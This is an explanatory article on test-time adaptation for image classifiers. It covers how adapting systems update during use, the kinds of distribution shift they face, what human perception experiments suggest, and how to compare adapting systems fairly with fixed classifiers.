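# Test-Time Adaptation and Online Learning for Robustness to Novel Inputs

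## Fixed and adapting perception systems

Test-time adaptation means updating a trained machine-learning model on unlabeled inputs while the model is in use. In computer vision, engineers usually train an image classifier once on labeled pictures, then freeze it and use the same calculation to label every later image. This is a *fixed classifier*, whose weights and internal statistics don't change after deployment. An *adapting system* starts from a trained *source model* and changes its weights, its statistics or a stored memory in response to the inputs it receives. The natural fixed classifier to compare it with is the unchanged source model.

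A system that learns in small, rapid steps may handle novel inputs (inputs unlike its training data) better than one frozen after training. The main reason to hope so, given in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), is that designers cannot anticipate everything during training, so models will have to adapt to a changing world and improve from novel experience. The paper also calls for work on defending adaptive systems against poisoned data, since people can corrupt what such a system learns by manipulating its inputs.

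Measured gains can be modest. *FogTTA* (Abedi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapted an object detector trained on clear-weather street scenes to synthetic fog, one unlabeled image at a time. On a separate set of foggy images, the unadapted detector scored 56.1 mAP (mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and naming objects). The adapted detector scored 57.6, and one trained directly on labeled fog scored 60.8, so adaptation closed about a third of the gap. Three earlier adaptation methods, built on other kinds of detector, scored between 28.7 and 33.7, so the choice of source model probably mattered far more in this comparison than adaptation did. Adaptation can also make a model less accurate. When *TENT* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adapted a model trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, the model's error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

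### How a classifier computes and learns

An image enters a neural network as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each color. The network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds them up, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The results, called activations, feed the next layer. This one-way computation from image to output is called a feed-forward pass. Antikythera's *Learning* describes the last step geometrically, with 128 activations marking a point in a 128-dimensional space and the weights of an output unit marking a direction in it. The unit responds more strongly the farther the point lies along that direction.

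The output layer produces one score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores s into class probabilities, which are positive and sum to one:

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "stop", "yield" and "speed limit", the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier outputs "stop".

A loss is a number that measures how bad an output is. Classifiers usually train on the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct class. If the sign really is a stop sign, the loss in this example is −ln 0.67, about 0.41; if it is a yield sign, the loss is about 1.41. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. A gradient step moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

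θ ← θ − η ∇ℓ(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, ℓ for the loss and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. Training repeats the step over many labeled images. After training, a fixed classifier performs only feed-forward passes.

### The adaptation loop

After deployment, nobody supplies the correct class, so an adapting system cannot compute the loss it was trained on. Instead, it minimizes a *proxy loss*, which it can calculate without labels. One common choice is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k, which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class and largest when it spreads the probability evenly. In the example above, H is 0.83, against a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. Lowering H makes the model more confident, which helps only when its confident answers tend to be right. Another choice is the loss on a self-supervised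 task, whose correct answers come from the image itself. For example, the system can rotate an image by a multiple of 90 degrees and predict the angle.

With φ for whatever part of the system may change, the loop runs as follows.

1. Receive a batch of unlabeled inputs, which may hold a single image.
2. Predict: run a feed-forward pass and output class probabilities.
3. Compute the proxy loss.
4. Update φ, by a gradient step on the proxy loss, by re-estimating internal statistics, or by writing to a memory.
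5. Keep the new φ for the next batch, or discard it and restore the source model.

Methods differ in whether they update the model before or after predicting. Tent (Wang and colleagues) takes its gradient step after predicting, so the step helps only from the next batch onward. However, Tent re-estimates its normalization statistics, the means and variances used to rescale activations, in time for the current batch. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced test-time training, which updates the weights on each image before labeling it.

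*A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (Corrales and Ríos Insua, 2026) defines a function τ(T) as the time of the latest input that may influence the prediction at time T. Online learning, in which a learner makes each prediction before receiving the label or other feedback, conventionally sets τ(T) = T − 1, whereas most test-time adaptation sets τ(T) = T. The current image carries information about the conditions the system is working in, and because it contains no label, the system can learn from it before predicting without seeing the answer.

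Updating the model before it predicts delays the prediction. *Tempora* (2026) describes a test protocol that accounts for this delay. If adapting to a batch takes time δ and the system has only time γ per batch, a fallback model labels the next ⌈δ/γ⌉ − 1 batches without adaptation. At γ = 100 milliseconds and δ = 250 milliseconds, a moving car would rely on the fallback model for two batches after each one it adapts to.

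### Four ways for an input to be new

Suppose engineers have trained a road-sign classifier on photographs taken in clear weather. This is realistic, since all five datasets in *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (2024), a study of sign recognition, came from sunny conditions, and the study lists performance in rain, fog and snow among its limitations.

A stop sign in fog has a *new appearance*. Its edges blur and its contrast drops, but it belongs to a class the model knows and its correct label is what it always was. Let x be an image and y its correct label, and let p_S and p_T be the distributions of the training data (the source) and of the data in use (the target). Any difference between the two is a distribution shift, and fog is an instance of *covariate shift*:

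p_S(x) ≠ p_T(x), while p_S(y | x) = p_T(y | x)

Under covariate shift, the images change but the rule that links image to label stays the same. Corrales and Ríos Insua point out that a model that was right about every possible image would therefore lose no accuracy. Real models lose accuracy because they are reliable only near their training data, and adaptation tries to extend the region where they are reliable toward the new images.

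Now suppose the car crosses a border and encounters a type of sign absent from the training set, which is a *new class*. Softmax divides all the probability among the classes the classifier already has, so every label it can output is wrong, and an update that lowers entropy can only raise its confidence in a wrong label. A useful system would have to detect that the sign is unknown or acquire a new class for it.

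With a *new task*, the labeling rule changes. A freight company might want signs sorted by whether they apply to heavy trucks, and might show the rule with a few labeled examples. Here p(y | x) differs between training and use. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) lists this as concept shift when the distribution of images stays the same. The model has to learn the company's rule from the labeled examples, because any number of unlabeled photographs could be the same ones it trained on.

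Finally, someone may alter a stop sign so that drivers still read "stop" while the classifier outputs "speed limit". This resembles covariate shift because the correct label has not changed, but unlike fog, the alteration is designed to fool the model. If the system adapts, the attacker can also target its updates. Hendrycks and colleagues observed in 2021 that existing defenses were typically static and suggested that future ones could evolve during use. Adaptation would then be part of the defense as well as a vulnerability.

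Inputs on real roads are harder to categorize. Hendrycks and colleagues collected stop signs that were tilted, partly hidden, shown on an LED panel, held upside down by a traffic officer, or printed on a shirt. The tilted sign differs from a standard one in appearance. The sign on the shirt may look ordinary in a close crop, but a car should ignore it, and it needs information from outside the crop to know that.

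One further shift involves no novel image at all. Under *label shift* the classes occur in different proportions while each class looks as it did before:

p_S(y) ≠ p_T(y), while p_S(x | y) = p_T(x | y)

A car that leaves a city for a motorway passes fewer stop signs and more speed-limit signs. An adapting system can make errors here even though every image is familiar, because it adapts using the mix of classes in its recent inputs. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, note that deployments often combine this kind of label shift with covariate shift.

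Published evidence covers these cases very unevenly. *Tempora* reports that adaptation research mostly tests methods on covariate shift from artificial image corruptions, such as added noise or blur. *Remembering by Reconstructing* (2026) finds the same emphasis in work on long streams, and that the methods are often highly sensitive to their settings and can struggle under label shift. A good result in fog is therefore evidence that a method can handle changes in appearance, but very little evidence that it can handle unknown or adversarial signs.

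### Learning and extra computation

A system can improve its answers during use without learning anything. For example, it might classify five crops of the same photograph and average the probabilities, which takes five feed-forward passes and leaves the model unchanged. Niu and colleagues distinguish test-time learning from what they call test-time scaling by whether the system's state changes. In test-time learning, the system uses information from its inputs or from outside feedback to change something writable (weights, statistics, a prompt, a memory), then uses the changed version. In test-time scaling, the system improves its answers by using more computation per input, typically with no lasting change.

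Every network produces temporary values as it runs, but Niu and colleagues do not count these ordinary activations and caches as changes in state unless feedback deliberately modifies them. By that standard, in-context learning, where a model reads a few labeled examples alongside the new input without changing its weights, counts as computation with unchanged state, despite its name. Logging the day's images for a separate retraining run also falls outside this definition of adaptation, because the deployed system does not benefit from them until engineers install a new version.

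For an engineer, the two approaches differ partly in resource use and risk. Gradient updates require the system to store intermediate activations, which takes memory. Niu and colleagues cite 5,165 MB for Tent on a mid-sized vision model, compared with 832 MB for prediction alone. Extra computation that leaves the model unchanged also takes time, but its mistakes affect only the current input, while a bad update can also make predictions worse on later inputs.

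### How much evidence, and for how long

How far a bad update spreads depends on two choices, which Niu and colleagues treat as independent. The supervision horizon is the amount of evidence used for one update: a single image, a batch, or a longer history. The persistence horizon is how long the update lasts. An *episodic update* applies to one input or batch, and then the system restores the source model. A *continual update* stays in place for later inputs.

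Test-time training shows that the amount of data used for an update and how long the update lasts can vary separately. Both versions adapt to a single image at a time. The standard version takes ten gradient steps on the image, makes a prediction, and discards the update, while the online version takes one step and keeps it. When Sun and colleagues ran the online version on 50,000 images with one severe type of corruption, accuracy was well above its starting point after 10,000 images and still rising at the end. They had shuffled the images and held the corruption constant, which favors a method that keeps its updates. They specify the online version for shifts that stay the same or change smoothly.

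Tent adapts using whole batches of inputs, and experimenters may keep its updates or reset them. Many benchmark runs keep updates throughout one type of corruption, then restore the source model before the next, but a car gets no signal when conditions change. Maharana and colleagues identify forgetting (the model loses what made the source model good) and error accumulation (early mistakes feed later updates) as dangers of adapting without resets. *GoTTA be Diverse* (2026) grades data streams by difficulty, from one constant shift with well-mixed classes to drifting conditions in which some classes dominate, such as a foggy morning followed by an afternoon of motorway signs.

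### A short history

The oldest of these methods change only normalization statistics. Adaptive batch normalization, published in 2018, replaced the statistics of the training data with those of the new data. In 2019, Sun and colleagues introduced test-time training, which required a special training phase to prepare the self-supervised task. Tent (2020, published in 2021) removed that requirement by minimizing entropy on an off-the-shelf model, while two other groups working in 2020 re-estimated normalization statistics during testing. CoTTA (2022) addressed continual streams, where conditions change repeatedly and no reset is available, and Maharana and colleagues trace the growth of research on this problem to it. More recent work adapts vision-language models such as CLIP, which classify an image by matching it against written descriptions. These systems can adjust the text or a memory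 of past images without changing the image network. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) compared these approaches under controlled conditions and found that none was best in every case. Updating normalization layers was less competitive on natural and fine-grained shifts but much stronger on corrupted images.

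## Evidence from human perception

One argument for adapting systems starts from human perception, which handles many novel inputs well and doesn't finish its work in a single pass. The argument has three premises:

1. People are more robust to novel inputs than feed-forward networks.
2. Their advantage takes time to appear.
3. What happens in that time is learning.

If all three are true, a classifier that learns in small steps during use would imitate the process that makes people robust. If people instead use the time for computation that causes no lasting change, engineers could copy them by giving a classifier more computation per image without updating its weights.

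### Objects in unusual poses

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) measured both robustness and how it depends on viewing time. The researchers rendered 3D models of 51 kinds of object, such as a canoe and a corkscrew, upright and rotated, with no background. They used EfficientNet, a strong image classifier, to select 51 rotated images that it labeled correctly and 45 that it got wrong. For each image the viewer chose between the correct name and a wrong one that EfficientNet had ranked highly, so guessing would score 50%.

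Half of the 24 participants saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, after which a flickering checkerboard covered the screen to interrupt further visual processing. Everyone later saw the images again with no time limit and took about two seconds on each. The study also ran the same test on five vision-only networks, not including EfficientNet.

| Viewer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
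|---|---|---|
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five vision-only networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

The rise from 69.8% to 88.4% is the clearest evidence that robustness takes time, because the two groups did the same task and differed only in how long they saw each image. The further rise to 98.9% could also have other causes, because people had already glimpsed the images and both names stayed on screen beside the picture, so they could check each name against it. Ollikka and colleagues expected the earlier glimpse to make little difference because the untimed task was easy.

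Choosing images that one network had misclassified made the test harder for other networks. On the rotated images that EfficientNet got wrong, the five networks averaged 54.2%, barely better than guessing. On the images it got right, they averaged 80.0%, while people with unlimited time scored nearly 100%. The human advantage was smaller on this fairer half of the images, but still large.

Although people at 40 milliseconds scored about as well as the networks, they made different mistakes. Ollikka and colleagues compared errors using a measure called error consistency:

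κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), where c_exp = p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j)

Here c_obs is the share of images on which two viewers are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance, given their accuracies p_i and p_j. Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time would match on 58% of images by chance. If they match on 79%, κ is 0.5. The networks' errors matched one another more than they matched people's, so a person given little time to look is a poor model of a feed-forward network, even when their scores agree. For example, the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognized it from its overall structure.

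Among the vision-language models tested on rotated objects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5% and GPT-4o 84.8%, but Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, almost level with people. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results can't establish that people still have an advantage over the models of 2026. Gemini's score may reflect more varied training data, an ability to compare both names with the picture, or training on the test objects themselves, which were available online. Gemini's weights presumably did not change between questions, as is normal for commercial models. If so, a model can come close to human accuracy on unusual poses without learning anything during the test.

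### Adversarial images shown to people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether adversarial images, like the altered stop sign described earlier, also mislead people who see them only briefly. They altered photographs so that a group of ten networks would confuse cats with dogs, spiders with snakes, or broccoli with cabbage. Each network had an extra input layer that imitated the eye's loss of sharpness away from the center of gaze. The alterations changed pixel values by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, enough for people to notice. Thirty-eight people saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by masking patterns, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

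To check whether people did worse simply because the alterations degraded the images, the researchers flipped each alteration upside down before adding it to a control image, which kept the amount of distortion the same but misaligned it with the photograph. In the cat and dog task, 22 of 35 people were less accurate on the adversarial images than on the flipped controls, as were 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes and 23 of 32 with vegetables. In another test, neither answer was correct. For example, people in the cat and dog task might see an airplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog. For all three pairs, people chose the targeted class more often than chance, so the alterations influenced which class people saw.

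The effect was modest. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report what appear to be the same data and estimate that the adversarial images raised error rates by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped controls.

Elsayed and colleagues thought that people with unlimited time were generally not fooled by adversarial images, and proposed two explanations. Feedback and sideways connections in the brain might make unhurried viewers more robust. Alternatively, unhurried viewers might still be vulnerable to attacks designed for a brain with such connections, even though attacks designed for feed-forward networks fail on them. The researchers had little evidence that time protects people. They invited readers to look at the images themselves and, for one spider picture, reported an email survey of 13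 participants.

Veerabadran and colleagues later tested people without time limits and found that the influence persists. In three experiments, each with nearly 400 people, participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In two of the experiments, the photograph showed something else. Participants favored the version that networks also scored as more cat-like, by about 3 to 5 percentage points above chance in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. In the most demanding experiment, one version might be altered toward "cat" and the other toward "truck", and people's choices changed with the category they were asked about, which a general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture could not explain.

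This weakens the idea that people resist adversarial images because they have time to look, but people are still more robust than networks. When an alteration changed pixel values by at most 2, people chose the targeted version on 52% of trials, while a network chose it on 85.3%, even though the attack had been designed using other networks. The experimenters had also designed the task so that the photograph's real content didn't help people answer. When people had to classify a single altered image, they made few errors. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference, including people's richer visual experience, their knowledge of three-dimensional structure, and feedback connections. None of these requires a person to learn anything new from the image they are viewing.

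Researchers disagree about how far people and networks respond to the same features. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could anticipate machine labels for many kinds of image, including patterns that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks fell to near chance after controlling for the choice of images, the answer options and other details of the design. Its experiments suggest that people had often made educated guesses from superficial features such as color. The side-by-side experiments avoid much of this problem but found small effects.

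### Three processes that take time

Ollikka and colleagues suggest that when people need more than 40 milliseconds to recognize a tilted canoe, the brain may be using the extra time to gather more evidence from a noisy signal, or for recurrent processing, in which signals travel back to earlier stages of the visual system or sideways within a stage. This lets one part revise its response in light of another's. Earlier studies that they cite suggest that visual information flows mainly forward for about the first 80 milliseconds before recurrent processing begins, and that masks like the checkerboard disrupt recurrent processing. This fits the large improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds. Exchanges with regions beyond the visual system, and the eye movements they help direct, probably come too late to explain most of that improvement.

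Recurrent processing can work with unchanged connections. *Brain-like combination of feedforward and recurrent network components achieves prototype extraction* (2022) describes a network trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. A feed-forward part turns each image into a pattern of activations, and a recurrent part then revises the pattern over 20 rounds. In each round, unit j adds up its input from the other units,

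s_j = b_j + Σ_i π_i w_ij

and a softmax over each group of competing units turns these totals into new activations π_j. The weights w_ij and biases b_j stay as they were after training. The pattern settles toward one typical of the training digits, which removes much of the distortion. When the researchers tested the network on 900 distorted digits, the revised patterns gave higher accuracy at every distortion level except the mildest. They did worse than the feed-forward patterns on three of the nine types of distortion, and the researchers could not explain why. Since only the activations change, this is extra computation rather than adaptation in the sense that Niu and colleagues use.

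In short-lived sensory adaptation, earlier input affects how a person perceives later input. After someone watches a waterfall for a minute, the rocks beside it seem to drift upward for a few seconds. The nearest equivalent in an adapting system is probably a set of normalization statistics calculated from recent inputs, which soon changes when the inputs do.

Learning leaves a change that persists after a delay. To distinguish it from the other two processes, an experimenter has to test people on later inputs, preferably days afterward. The unusual-poses and adversarial experiments weren't designed to do this, so neither can show that people used the extra viewing time to learn.

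### Learning to understand distorted speech

Some of the clearest evidence of rapid perceptual learning comes from hearing. Noise vocoding divides speech into a few frequency bands and replaces the sound in each band with noise of matching loudness. The result sounds like a harsh whisper, and first-time listeners may understand almost nothing. In *Lexical information drives perceptual learning of distorted speech*, Davis, Johnsrude and colleagues (2005) found that the share of words listeners reported correctly rose from near 0% to 70% over 30 sentences. The improvement carried over from one sentence to the next, so longer processing of each sentence can't explain it on its own.

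Listeners improved faster if they knew the words in a distorted sentence before hearing it. Training on sentences of made-up words produced no learning, but training on sentences of real words did, even when the sentences made no sense. Davis and colleagues concluded that knowledge of words drives the learning. A listener who recognizes a word knows what its sounds should have been, and can use this much as a network uses a label in training. However, Hervais-Adelman and colleagues found in 2008 that training on vocoded nonwords helped as much as training on real words, so listeners may not always need word knowledge to learn.

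Knowing the words makes distorted speech sound clearer right away. *Top-Down Influences of Written Text on Perceived Clarity of Degraded Speech* distinguishes this immediate effect from the gradual improvement that comes with exposure. Only the gradual improvement is learning. According to *Perceptual Learning of Noise-Vocoded Speech Under Divided Attention*, listeners can improve substantially within five trials of hearing a new kind of degraded speech.

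The improvement can also last. In *Lexico-semantic and acoustic-phonetic processes in the perception of noise-vocoded speech*, people recognized vocoded speech better when they returned after one to two weeks without hearing any, even though they had received no explicit training. Because the tests were given in a fixed order, it is impossible to tell whether they improved during the first session or between sessions. Either way, the change lasted much longer than a waterfall illusion does. In *Rapid but specific perceptual learning partially explains individual differences*, people retained what they had quickly learned about artificially speeded speech, but this learning was as specific to the material they had heard as learning from longer training.

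This resembles a continual update on unlabeled inputs, because the appearance of familiar words has changed and exposure to many examples of one distortion helps with the next. It supports the idea that people learn rapidly from novel inputs, but the learning takes several sentences, whereas the improvement in the unusual-poses study took about a tenth of a second of additional viewing.

### The runtime learning hypothesis

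In *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items*, German, Cui and colleagues (2023) propose a faster kind of learning for new tasks. Someone may know foxes and wolves well without ever having had to tell them apart. According to the runtime learning hypothesis, when that person has to do so, the brain retrieves or imagines a few especially good examples of each animal, quickly trains a small network on them, and uses that network to answer. These examples are labeled, unlike the inputs in test-time adaptation.

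The researchers first used a simulation to test whether a few good examples are enough to help a network learn. They further trained a network, pretrained on a large image collection, on 1,000 images from ten classes. Compared with training on randomly chosen images, training on the images whose labels people had agreed on most made the network 9% better on new images, while training on those they had disagreed on most made it 18% worse. This shows that careful selection helps a network learn from few examples, but the simulation did not directly test whether people learn this way.

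Three experiments then looked for signs of such learning in people:

- In the first, 141 people identified handwritten digits shown for a tenth of a second. The researchers analyzed the 98 who were right at least 75% of the time. They trained small networks on the 20 digits that people had recognized fastest, on the 20 slowest, on random sets of 20, or on all 320, using slightly shifted and rotated copies to enlarge each set. Training on the fastest digits gave higher accuracy than training on random ones. Training on all 320 improved accuracy by only a further 5%. Networks trained on the fastest digits also gave the best match to people's reaction times, because they were most confident about the digits that people identified quickly.
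- The second used Devanagari characters, which participants were unlikely to know. Of 123 people, 54 learned well enough for the researchers to include them. The pattern of results was the same, although the fastest characters gave networks a smaller advantage in accuracy.
- In the third, the researchers taught 39 people from the fastest characters in the second experiment and 49 from the slowest. Both groups had 40 training trials. On new characters, where guessing would score 25%, they averaged 51.3% and 36% respectively.

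The third experiment is good evidence that people learn better from clear examples. But the experimenters supplied those examples, and German and colleagues acknowledge that this is "external" learning, while their hypothesis concerns internal training from memory. The reaction-time results fit the hypothesis but have a simpler explanation. Typical digits are easy to recognize, so people who learned digits years ago would respond quickly to the same ones that a network trained on typical examples labels confidently. They wouldn't need any new training when the task began. German and colleagues argue that the match is too broad to come only from the 20 digits used in training, but long-established knowledge could still be the cause.

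The evidence for all three premises together is therefore incomplete. The unusual-poses study supports the first for vision-only networks and the second for rotated objects. The adversarial studies support the first but offer little support for the second. The speech experiments show that people learn quickly from novel inputs, though over a series of them, and the runtime learning experiments don't settle whether people train themselves from memory. Vision may also benefit from learning across inputs. Ollikka and colleagues note that seeing an object at one angle makes it much easier to recognize at another. Such learning helps with the next view, but recurrent processing is the better-supported explanation for how people process the current one. Human perception is thus a stronger argument for updates that carry over to similar inputs than for retraining a network on each image before labeling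 it.

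## How to compare an adapting system with a fixed classifier

Whether adaptation appears to beat a fixed classifier depends heavily on how the experimenter sets up the comparison. Ideally, the experimenter chooses the shifts, baselines, stream order, tuning rule, time limit and measures in that order, before seeing any results.

### Shifts

Most comparisons use CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built both in 2019 by applying artificial corruptions to ordinary test photographs. The standard set has 15 corruptions, each at five severities, for 75 conditions. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather (such as synthetic snow and fog) and digital effects (such as JPEG compression). CIFAR-10-C starts from 10,000 small images in ten classes, and ImageNet-C from 50,000 larger ones in 1,000 classes. According to *Tempora*, ResNet-50, a widely used image network, labels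 76.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly but only about 18% of the corrupted ones.

Many studies test only severity 5, where adaptation helps most. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, ran Tent on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. Tent raised mean accuracy from 56.5% to 81.4% at severity 5, but only from 86.9% to 90.9% at severity 1. It lowered accuracy in a few conditions, all at severities 1 to 3, which a test at severity 5 alone would have missed.

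Neither benchmark tests images from classes the model doesn't know, unequal class proportions, or corruptions designed to deceive the model. The fog is also simulated, added by computer to clear photographs.

Office-Home is a common test of more natural shifts. It contains about 15,600 images of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles: artistic images, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. Experimenters train a model on one style and test it on another. Yu, Sheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that methods behaved very differently on corruptions than on changes of style. Re-estimating normalization statistics raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 18.2% to 31.7% but lowered it slightly on Office-Home, from 59.8% to 59.3%. T3A, which adjusts only the final classifier, raised accuracy on Office-Home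 to 63.8% but lowered it from 53.6% to 37.7% on CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes and the same corruptions as ImageNet-C.

Experimenters can't vary the severity of a shift in Office-Home, its conditions don't change gradually, and all four of its styles share the same classes. Other benchmarks fill some of these gaps, such as CCC for slowly changing corruptions and TTA-VLM for vision-language models. Someone building the road-sign classifier would still need photographs taken in real fog, a stream in which the mix of signs changes, and plenty of clear-weather images to check that adaptation doesn't make the classifier worse on them.

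### Baselines

If an adapting system beats its source model, then adapting was better than doing nothing. The experimenter needs three more baselines to find out where the gain came from and whether it could have been achieved with less computation.

1. The unchanged source model. Any condition where the adapting system scores lower than this is one where the engineer should have left the model alone.
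2. A fixed model with the same training. The special training phase that test-time training needs may make a network more robust even if it never adapts, so the fair opponent is a frozen copy of that network. The same goes for augmentation, the use of altered copies of images. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, point out that three of the methods they tested adapt using some of the same alterations that produce the benchmark corruptions. A fixed model trained with those alterations would share the advantage.
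3. Statistics re-estimated without gradient steps. This is a very simple form of adaptation that adds almost no computation. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's experiment it raised mean accuracy by 12.2 points, while Tent, which also takes gradient steps, raised it by 13.3. More than nine-tenths of Tent's gain was therefore available without gradients.
4. A stronger pretrained fixed model. Yu and colleagues measured 31.6% on ImageNet-C for an unadapted vision transformer, almost exactly what ResNet-50 achieved with re-estimated statistics. An engineer could have had the same gain by downloading a different model.

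Adaptation can still improve on the fourth baseline. EATA, which takes gradient steps only on images it scores as reliable, raised the same transformer to 64.8%. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) argues that a method matters far more to practitioners if it improves the most robust model available. But a larger fixed model and an adapting system both use extra time and memory, so the comparison is fairest when both are allowed the same amount of each.

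### Order of the stream and batch size

An adapting system that keeps its updates can give different answers to the same images if they arrive in a different order. In *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, Jhawar and Wang (2026) compared five options, including keeping the source model. They built pairs of streams from CIFAR-100-C with exactly the same images, shuffled in one stream and arranged in a correlated order in the other. Changing the order could change which option was best.

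Resets also affect the results. Yu and colleagues found that Tent averaged 43.8% accuracy when they tested it on each ImageNet-C corruption separately, but 37.1% when the corruptions followed one another in a single stream. A comparison should use the same input order and resets that the deployed system will have.

Batch size affects how much evidence each update uses. Jhawar and Wang analyze this effect for a simple classifier that sorts inputs by one number, x. Two equally common classes center on +μ and −μ, each with standard deviation σ, and the classifier's threshold is zero. If new conditions move every x by the same amount, δ, the system can keep its threshold or move it to the mean of n unlabeled inputs.

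The variance of x is μ² + σ², because the inputs differ both between and within classes. The mean of n inputs therefore has a standard error of √((μ² + σ²)/n), and moving the threshold adds an error of about this size. Jhawar and Wang prove that there is exactly one critical shift, below which it is better to do nothing:

δ_c ≈ √(μ² + σ²) / √n

With μ = 2 and σ = 1, the critical shift is about 0.56 for a batch of 16 inputs and 0.28 for a batch of 64, so smaller batches can correct only larger shifts.

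The formula assumes that the classes stay equally common. If inputs from the positive class become more frequent, the mean rises although no class has moved. The system then raises its threshold when it should lower it. A car on a motorway full of speed-limit signs could go wrong in a similar way.

Published results on real networks also vary with batch size. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) reports that Tent's accuracy on most CIFAR-10-C corruptions changed considerably between batches of 1 and 16, and much less between 16 and 128. Batch size may also help explain conflicting results on DomainNet126, a larger collection of drawings, paintings and photographs, though the experiments differed in other ways too. Yu and colleagues used batches of 64 and found that EATA raised accuracy from 56.7% to 60.9%. Cygert and colleagues found that, with batches of 10, EATA reached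 54.4% even with the best settings they tried, slightly below the source model's 54.7%.

### Tuning without labels

Before deployment, engineers have to choose hyperparameters, the settings that the system doesn't learn for itself, such as the learning rate. They normally try several values and keep whichever gives the highest accuracy on labeled validation images, but an adapting system is meant for conditions in which no such labels exist.

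*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) introduced the TTAB benchmark, used it to test ten algorithms, and identified three pitfalls. Hyperparameters are very hard to choose, partly because each update depends on the batches before it, so a setting that works early in a stream may fail later. The benefit of adaptation varies greatly with the source model. Even with favorable tuning, no method handled all the common kinds of shift.

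TTAB's comparison relied on oracle selection, which means choosing the settings that score best according to the test labels. That measures what a method could achieve with perfect tuning, and nobody can do it in deployment. Cygert and colleagues add that it favors methods with more settings to try. They tested seven methods on five datasets using selection rules that an engineer could actually apply. Some of their results on ImageNet-C, where the source model scored 18.0%, were:

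| How the settings were chosen | Tent | EATA | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy on all test labels (oracle) | 31.4% | 36.0% | 25.0% |
| Best accuracy on 100 test labels | 30.3% | 32.3% | 23.6% |
| Best accuracy on the original kind of data | 28.0% | 28.9% | 24.2% |
| Best accuracy on a different corrupted dataset | 31.1% | 14.6% | 23.9% |
| Lowest entropy on the test images | 1.5% | 2.0% | 22.6% |

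Choosing settings by entropy worked very badly for Tent and EATA because both methods already minimize entropy. Settings that reduce entropy too far score well under this rule, even though the model ends up confidently giving nearly every image the same label. EATA has more settings than Tent and gained more from perfect tuning, but across the five datasets Tent ranked above EATA under four of the five label-free rules. MEMO resets the model after every image, so its mistakes can't build up and its settings matter much less. It was also about ten times slower than the other methods.

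Choosing settings with a hundred labeled test images usually brought accuracy within one point of the oracle. A sample that small can rule out settings that ruin the model, though it can't measure accuracy precisely. If neither test labels nor the original data are available, Cygert and colleagues recommend choosing settings by a rule that differs from the method's own objective. For an entropy-minimizing method, this means choosing settings that give consistent predictions on altered copies of an image.

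Longer streams made tuning harder. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C test images ten times, Tent reached only 28.7% accuracy with settings chosen on a different dataset, compared with 60.4% with oracle settings. Choosing settings by accuracy on the original kind of data avoided those that ruin the model, though it usually came a few points short of the oracle. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* had earlier proposed tuning on a few held-out ImageNet-C corruptions, then using the same settings everywhere. This keeps test labels out of the tuning, but the settings may not suit a longer stream or a different kind of shift.

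Later work has not solved the problem. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025), which covers systems that outline structures in medical images, found that entropy and consistency fluctuate too much for stable tuning across hospitals. Jhawar and Wang show that some failures are unavoidable. Suppose two equally likely streams look identical in every statistic that a selection rule uses, but adaptation helps in one and harms in the other. The rule must make the same choice in both, so it will be wrong half the time. The only remedy is more informative evidence, such as the order of the inputs or a few labels.

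### Time limits

Most published accuracies come from tests in which the next batch waits until the system has finished adapting. Alfarra and colleagues removed this wait in their 2024 protocol, described earlier, in which a fallback model labels the batches that arrive while the system is busy. *MIRA* (2026) used this protocol on ImageNet-C, with batches arriving as fast as the unadapted model could process them, and found that Tent's accuracy fell from 42.7% to 39.0%.

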